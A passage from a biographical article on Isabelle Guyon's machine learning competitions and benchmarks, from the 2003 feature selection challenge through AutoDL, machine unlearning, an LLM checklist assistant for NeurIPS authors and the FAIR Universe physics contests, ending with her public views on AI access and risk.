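The papers in the 2003 special issue used so many different datasets that nobody could compare their methods fairly, and the review called for a common benchmark. Guyon also had a more personal reason for organising competitions. According to Benefunder, she realised that if she gave her own problems to many scientists, one of them might improve on her solutions.

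Her first challenge was part of the 2003 workshops at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference that is now called NeurIPS. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, describe five tasks, each with two categories to tell apart:

| Dataset | Subject | Variables | Planted useless variables | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
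| Arcene | Mass spectrometry | 10,000 | 30% | 100 | 700 |
| Dexter | Text classification | 20,000 | 50% | 300 | 2,000 |
| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50% | 800 | 800 |
| Gisette | Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 30% | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Madelon | Artificial data | 500 | 96% | 2,000 | 1,800 |

The planted variables, called probes, were random numbers that resembled the real measurements. A good selection method should discard most of them, so the organisers could use them to check the selection as well as the predictions. In the Madelon dataset, no variable was informative on its own. The organisers also disguised the datasets so that nobody could benefit from having seen them before.

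Competitors received the test examples without their labels. For 12 weeks they could submit predictions for a separate validation set and see their scores immediately, but the final ranking used only the test set. This separation was important because anyone who sees enough scores on the same examples can gradually tune a method to them, which is another form of selection bias. The organizers ranked entries by accuracy and broke ties by the number of variables used, then by the share of probes among them.

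The challenge attracted 78 research groups, which made 1,863 validation entries. Only 20 qualified for the first final ranking, on 1 December, because it required results on all five tasks. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won. They first reduced each dataset to a few hundred inputs at most, either with simple tests on single variables or with principal component analysis, which combines many variables into a few. They then used Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights and learn how relevant each input is, together with a method that arranges similar examples in a tree.

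Their winning entry had an average error of 6.8%. Surprisingly, it used 80% of the variables, and almost half of those were probes. Another entry by Neal used less than 5% of the variables, very few of them probes, and had an error of 8.2%. Guyon and colleagues concluded that feature selection works, but a good classifier can do well without it.

Simple filters also did better than expected. Some of the top groups selected variables simply by ranking their correlation with the label, which somewhat weakened the case for more elaborate methods like SVM-RFE. Non-linear classifiers often beat linear ones even with far more variables than examples, as long as their weights were restrained in some way. Groups that used the same classifier, such as an SVM, got very different results depending on how they set it up. Guyon began planning a challenge about choosing those settings, which she later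 pursued in her AutoML competitions.

### ChaLearn, causes and the Higgs boson

In 2011 Guyon founded ChaLearn (Challenges in Machine Learning), a non-profit to organise such competitions. Anyone could enter, including students and hobbyists, and she saw the contests as a way of teaching as well as doing research. Her fellow directors have included Gideon Dror, who helped run the 2003 challenge, and Alexander Statnikov. The European research network Pascal2 and two American agencies, the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, funded her challenges, according to MLconf, and Microsoft, Google and Texas Instruments sponsored prizes.

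ChaLearn's 2013 cause-effect pairs challenge addressed the problem that had come out of her cancer work. Competitors received thousands of pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, with the names removed. For each pair, they had to decide from the numbers alone whether A caused B, B caused A, or neither. This can be possible because the data may fit one causal direction better than the other. If B is a curved function of A plus independent noise, a curve fitted in the right direction leaves errors unrelated to A, while one fitted backwards usually leaves errors that vary with B. The leading teams calculated many such statistics for each pair and trained ordinary classifiers on pairs with known answers. The best score was about 0.82, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1, which is not accurate enough for choosing a drug target.

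In 2014, Guyon and physicists from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, organised the Higgs boson challenge, which was about prediction alone. Competitors had to distinguish collisions that produced a Higgs boson, a particle discovered two years earlier, from much more common collisions that look similar. The organisers used simulated collisions because nobody knows for certain what happened in a real one. They supplied 250,000 labelled examples with 30 measurements each and withheld the labels of another 550,000.

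Physicists need a selection of collisions in which the signal stands out from chance fluctuations, so ordinary accuracy would have been a poor score. If a selection contains s expected Higgs events and b expected background events, the background typically fluctuates by about √b, so the score was close to s/√b. A classifier could score well even if it rejected many genuine Higgs events, as long as it rejected enough of the background.

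The challenge drew 1,785 teams. Gábor Melis won by combining many neural networks. Tianqi Chen and Tong He received a special award for XGBoost, a fast program for building large collections of decision trees. They had shared it with other competitors during the contest, and it later became a standard tool well outside physics.

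## What has she done at Paris-Saclay and Google, and what does she say about AI?

### The chair at Paris-Saclay

At Paris-Saclay, Guyon held a chair in big data and then one in artificial intelligence, funded by the ANR, France's national research agency. She joined Michèle Sebag and Marc Schoenauer's team, TAU (short for "Tackling the Underspecified"), which the university shares with Inria, the national computer science institute. From 2019 to 2021 she coordinated the university's master's programme in AI. Her students spend a lot of time learning how to collect and understand data, and she told Université Paris-Saclay that they must not use methods "blindly".

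She also worked with RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, on using machine learning to manage the flow of electricity. As usual, she turned part of the problem into a contest. In Learning to Run a Power Network, competitors train a program to operate a simulated grid, for instance by rerouting power when a line is close to overloading.

### Twenty minutes per dataset

Many of her contests in these years were about AutoML, software that chooses and tunes a model without an expert. Some of the winning programs, such as auto-sklearn, became widely used. In 2019 ChaLearn, Google and the Chinese company 4Paradigm started AutoDL, a series of contests on automating deep learning. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (Liu, Pavao and colleagues, 2022) describes the last and broadest contest in the series, which ran from December 2019 to April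 2020.

Competitors submitted a program instead of predictions. The organisers ran it, with no human help, on datasets the competitors had never seen. The datasets could contain images, videos, speech, text or tables of numbers, all converted to a common format, and the program had 20 minutes to learn each one.

For four months, teams could submit several times a day and see their scores on five practice datasets. Each team then submitted one final program, which the organisers ran on ten new datasets. The smallest had 836 training videos and the largest 2.6 million English texts.

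A program could make predictions at any time during the 20 minutes, and its score depended on how good they were throughout:

ALC = 1/log(1 + T/t₀) · ∫₀ᵀ s(t)/(t + t₀) dt

ALC stands for "area under the learning curve". T is the time limit of 1,200 seconds, t₀ is 60 seconds, and s(t) is the quality of the latest predictions at time t, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dividing by t + t₀ gives early predictions more weight. The first minute counts for 23% of the score and the last ten minutes for 21%, so a program benefited from making a rough prediction quickly and improving it later.

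Of the 54 teams, 19 did better in practice than a program that the organisers had assembled largely from winners of the earlier contests. Eight of these also supplied the required description of their method and received a final ranking. The team DeepWisdom won with a program that started from networks already trained on other data and from settings that had worked on earlier tasks. When the team removed these starting points, the scores fell sharply. Slower data loading also lowered the scores because it delayed the first predictions.

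The best programs could handle new datasets without help, as intended. But all nine that Liu and colleagues analysed first identified the data type, then applied a method that people had chosen for it. They would probably fail on an unfamiliar type, such as readings from other kinds of sensors. The time limit also ruled out neural architecture search, in which software designs the network.

### Codalab and Codabench

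The AutoDL contests ran on Codalab, an open-source competition platform for which Guyon is a community lead. Paris-Saclay maintains the public version. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, compared Codalab with six other platforms. In 2022 it had 120,000 registered users, while Google's Kaggle had about ten million. A typical contest on Codalab drew 30 entries, compared with 1,200 on Kaggle, so a company that wants a large audience would choose Kaggle. But Codalab is free, and organisers can score entries on their own computers, so a hospital could run a contest without giving its patient data even to the platform.

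Its successor, Codabench, is for benchmarks that stay open after a contest ends. *Codabench* (Xu, Escalera and colleagues, 2021), which Guyon co-wrote, explains that users can submit either programs or datasets, so a researcher can test a new method on fixed data or existing methods on new data.

### Machine learning as an experimental science

Guyon was programme co-chair of NeurIPS in 2016, general co-chair in 2017 and later a board member. According to NeurIPS, she and Evelyne Viegas also founded a workshop at the conference for competition organisers, which they ran with others from 2014 to 2019.

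Her 2022 keynote at the conference, *The Data-Centric Era*, was about machine learning becoming an experimental science. In the abstract, she cites recent analyses concluding that ever bigger data and deeper networks are "not a sustainable way of progressing". She writes that the field depends more and more on good data and benchmarks, to train models and to test whether they are reliable, fair and secure, and that data scientists already spend more time understanding problems and preparing data than designing models. Large models have improved enormously since 2022, so the warning about size looks premature. Her point about testing has held up better, because more capable models need harder tests.

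In October 2025, Guyon, Viegas and Adrien Pavao, who had worked on AutoDL and Codabench, published *AI Competitions and Benchmarks: The Science Behind the Contests*, a book on how to run such tests.

### From Google Brain to Google DeepMind

Guyon joined Google in October 2022, almost certainly at Google Brain, one of its two main AI laboratories. The van der Schaar Lab's *Inspiration Exchange*, a record of a discussion that December, lists her under Google Brain and Inria. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. The programme for her talk *Towards Data-Centric AutoML* that summer still used the name Google Brain, but her papers from 2024 use Google DeepMind.

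The merger does not seem to have changed the subject of her published work, which is still mostly data, evaluation and competitions. Google has said little about what she does as a director there. According to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*, in 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped aside as Google DeepMind's chief executive and some teams moved back into the parent company. It is unclear whether this affected her.

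She also advises other organisers. Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, thank her for helping with a contest on evaluating language models early in their training.

### Making a model forget

Her best-documented project with Google colleagues is the first NeurIPS competition on machine unlearning, held in 2023. If a company has trained a model on people's photographs and some of those people ask it to delete their data, it can easily delete the files, but the model's weights still depend on them. Retraining the model without those photographs would solve the problem, but retraining a large model is very expensive. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model.

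*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, which used a model that estimates people's ages from their faces. Entrants had to remove the influence of certain people's photographs from the model in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

Scoring was difficult because training is partly random, so even two properly retrained models differ. The organisers therefore ran each entry 512 times and compared the resulting models with 512 models retrained from scratch. For each deleted photograph, they measured every model's confidence in the correct answer and tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart.

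If a is the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones, then, leaving out a small constant, the rule gives

ε = max( log((1−a)/b), log((1−b)/a) )

A rule that does no better than a coin toss has a = b = ½, so ε = 0 and, as far as that rule can detect, the model has forgotten the photograph. With a = b = 0.1, ε is about 2.2. The organisers kept the largest ε for each photograph, since one successful rule is enough to expose a trace. Each step of 0.5 in ε halved the points, so an ε of 2.2 gave a sixteenth of the maximum.

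A useless model could score well on forgetting alone. The organisers therefore multiplied the average number of points by two ratios comparing the unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's, one for the remaining training data and one for test data. One leading entry removed 99% of the network's weights before repairing it. It had the best forgetting score of the methods the organisers analysed, but also the largest penalty for reduced accuracy.

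The contest attracted 1,121 teams. Most entries damaged the model, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise, then retrained it on the data it was allowed to keep. Several of the best entries beat existing methods. Triantafillou and colleagues call this substantial progress, but note that competitors had tuned their programs to the contest's score, while the older methods had not been tuned for it. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the top entries kept their lead after light tuning.

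Checking whether a model has forgotten something also poses a practical problem, because it took hundreds of retrained models, far more computing than the single retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Unlearning would save money only if a company could test a method once and then trust it on later requests.

### An assistant for filling in checklists

NeurIPS asks authors 15 questions about each paper, such as whether others could reproduce its experiments. In 2024 Guyon and six colleagues offered authors an assistant that checked their answers before submission, without showing the results to reviewers. It ran on Codabench and sent the paper to OpenAI's GPT-4 with one question at a time.

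Authors tried the checklist assistant on 234 papers. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) report that over 70% of those who answered a survey afterwards found it useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or checklist answers. Only 78 people responded, and all had volunteered to use the tool, so they may have been more favourable than authors in general.

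The most common complaint was inaccuracy, which 20 of 52 respondents mentioned. Fourteen found the assistant too strict. In one case, it agreed that a paper contained no theory, but then suggested that the authors state the assumptions behind their statistical models more clearly.

Authors could also cheat. When the researchers had an AI rewrite the justifications for each answer, without improving the paper, the assistant became much more lenient. This matters little when only the authors see the result, but it would matter if a conference used such scores to decide which papers to accept.

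By June 2026, AI could check much more than a form. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that the tool found 89.7% of the known errors in equations and proofs in a test set of 26 papers. Guyon's former Bell Labs colleague Corinna Cortes was a co-author of the paper, though Guyon was not.

### Fair Universe

Ten years after the 2014 Higgs boson challenge, Guyon and some of its other organisers returned to the subject with a harder question. In the first contest, the organisers had assumed that the simulated collisions were accurate. But a real detector may be slightly miscalibrated, and a classifier trained on perfect simulations will then give wrong answers without any warning.

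Benato, Bhimji and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*, describe the new task. Competitors received sets of simulated collisions distorted in up to six ways, by unknown amounts. They had to estimate μ, the number of Higgs events divided by the number that standard theory predicts, and give a range that should contain the true value 68.27% of the time. The score was

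−ln((w + 0.01) · f(c))

where w is the average width of the ranges and c is how often they contained the truth. The penalty f(c) is 1 when c is close to 68.27% and rises steeply on either side, most steeply when the ranges contain the truth too rarely, because physicists consider overconfidence the worse mistake.

A team from Vienna's Institute of High Energy Physics tied for first place with Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois. Their scores, −0.582 and −0.576, were too close to separate even after 100,000 simulated experiments. The finalists benefited a little from knowing that μ never exceeded 3 in the contest, which let them cut off their ranges there. A more important limitation is that the organisers told everyone which six distortions to expect, whereas a real detector can go wrong in ways nobody has thought of.

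The next contest, part of NeurIPS 2025, was about cosmology. Matter bends the light of distant galaxies and slightly distorts their apparent shapes, so astronomers can map the matter from these distortions. Competitors received 25,856 simulated maps from 101 model universes. They had to estimate how much matter each universe contains and how strongly that matter clumps, and again had to give uncertainties for their estimates.

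In *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the leading entries on new maps of the same 101 universes and on maps of ten others. Cmbagent, which relied on AI agents, came first on the 101 universes but was not among the leaders on the ten new ones. Shubhojit won on the new universes and had the best average. The organisers blamed overfitting. Their public leaderboard had used the same 101 universes as the training data, and they admitted that they could have warned competitors about it. Small differences on the second test do not mean much because it used only ten universes. The contest's second phase, on recognising maps unlike any in the training data, had not finished when they published these results.

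### Later honours

In 2023 Guyon received a Ten-Year Technical Impact Award from ICMI, a conference on how people and computers interact, and a best-paper award at the IEEE e-Science conference. She was nominated to the French Academy of Technologies in 2025 and became a Knight of the Legion of Honour in January 2026.

### What she says about AI

Guyon gave her fullest public statement on AI in September 2021, in her acceptance speech for the BBVA Foundation award. She named two great problems for research. The first was to put AI "in the hands of the many" so that "the powerful few" do not misuse it, and she presented her AutoML contests as a step towards that. The second was to use data properly and protect it, which includes reducing bias and not drawing conclusions from too little data.

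She has worked on the second problem herself. In Elhuyar's *We have to put artificial intelligence to the maximum number of people*, an interview from her trip to Bilbao to collect the award, she described making artificial medical records with two neural networks. One generates records and the other classifies records as real or artificial, until the artificial ones have the same statistical properties as the originals. Students can practise on them without seeing any patient's data. She acknowledged that the artificial records were not yet good enough for making real discoveries.

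The interview also touched on the fear that machines will become "superbeings", which had grown after a program beat a champion at the board game Go. The result had surprised Guyon too, because she had thought it was still a long way off. She did not explain why the fear was mistaken, but she saw a great opportunity in such machines and thought that people should use them and share them as widely as possible instead of being frightened.

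The wide access Guyon argues for also helps people who want to do harm. Many careful users do not make up for one who causes a disaster, and nobody can take back a free program once others have copied it. Her argument works best where the danger comes from unequal power, for example if only a few companies or governments could analyse everyone's data. It also suits the software she was talking about, since a program that tunes classifiers is less dangerous than one that can find security holes in other people's computers.

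Her closest reply came in 2020, when she told Université Paris-Saclay that AI "can be misused", but that people would probably make better use of it if as many as possible had access. Her prediction is about people in general and does not address the rare user who does great damage.

Guyon is more cautious in a chapter she co-wrote for the competitions book, *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2024). She and her co-authors advise anyone planning a dataset to ask how others might misuse it, whether the risk is worth taking and how to reduce it. They also recommend an ethics committee with at least one member from outside the organisation. Their advice implies that some datasets may be too risky to release, but it doesn't cover trained models.

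In September 2023 she discussed AI's prospects again in an interview with the podcast Eye on A.I. (2023). The published list of topics includes the future of chatbots, correcting bias, and combining SVMs with deep learning, but not catastrophic risk. Guyon does not seem to have made any public statement on that subject between 2023 and 2026. The closest she has come is her remark about "superbeings", made before ChatGPT was released.
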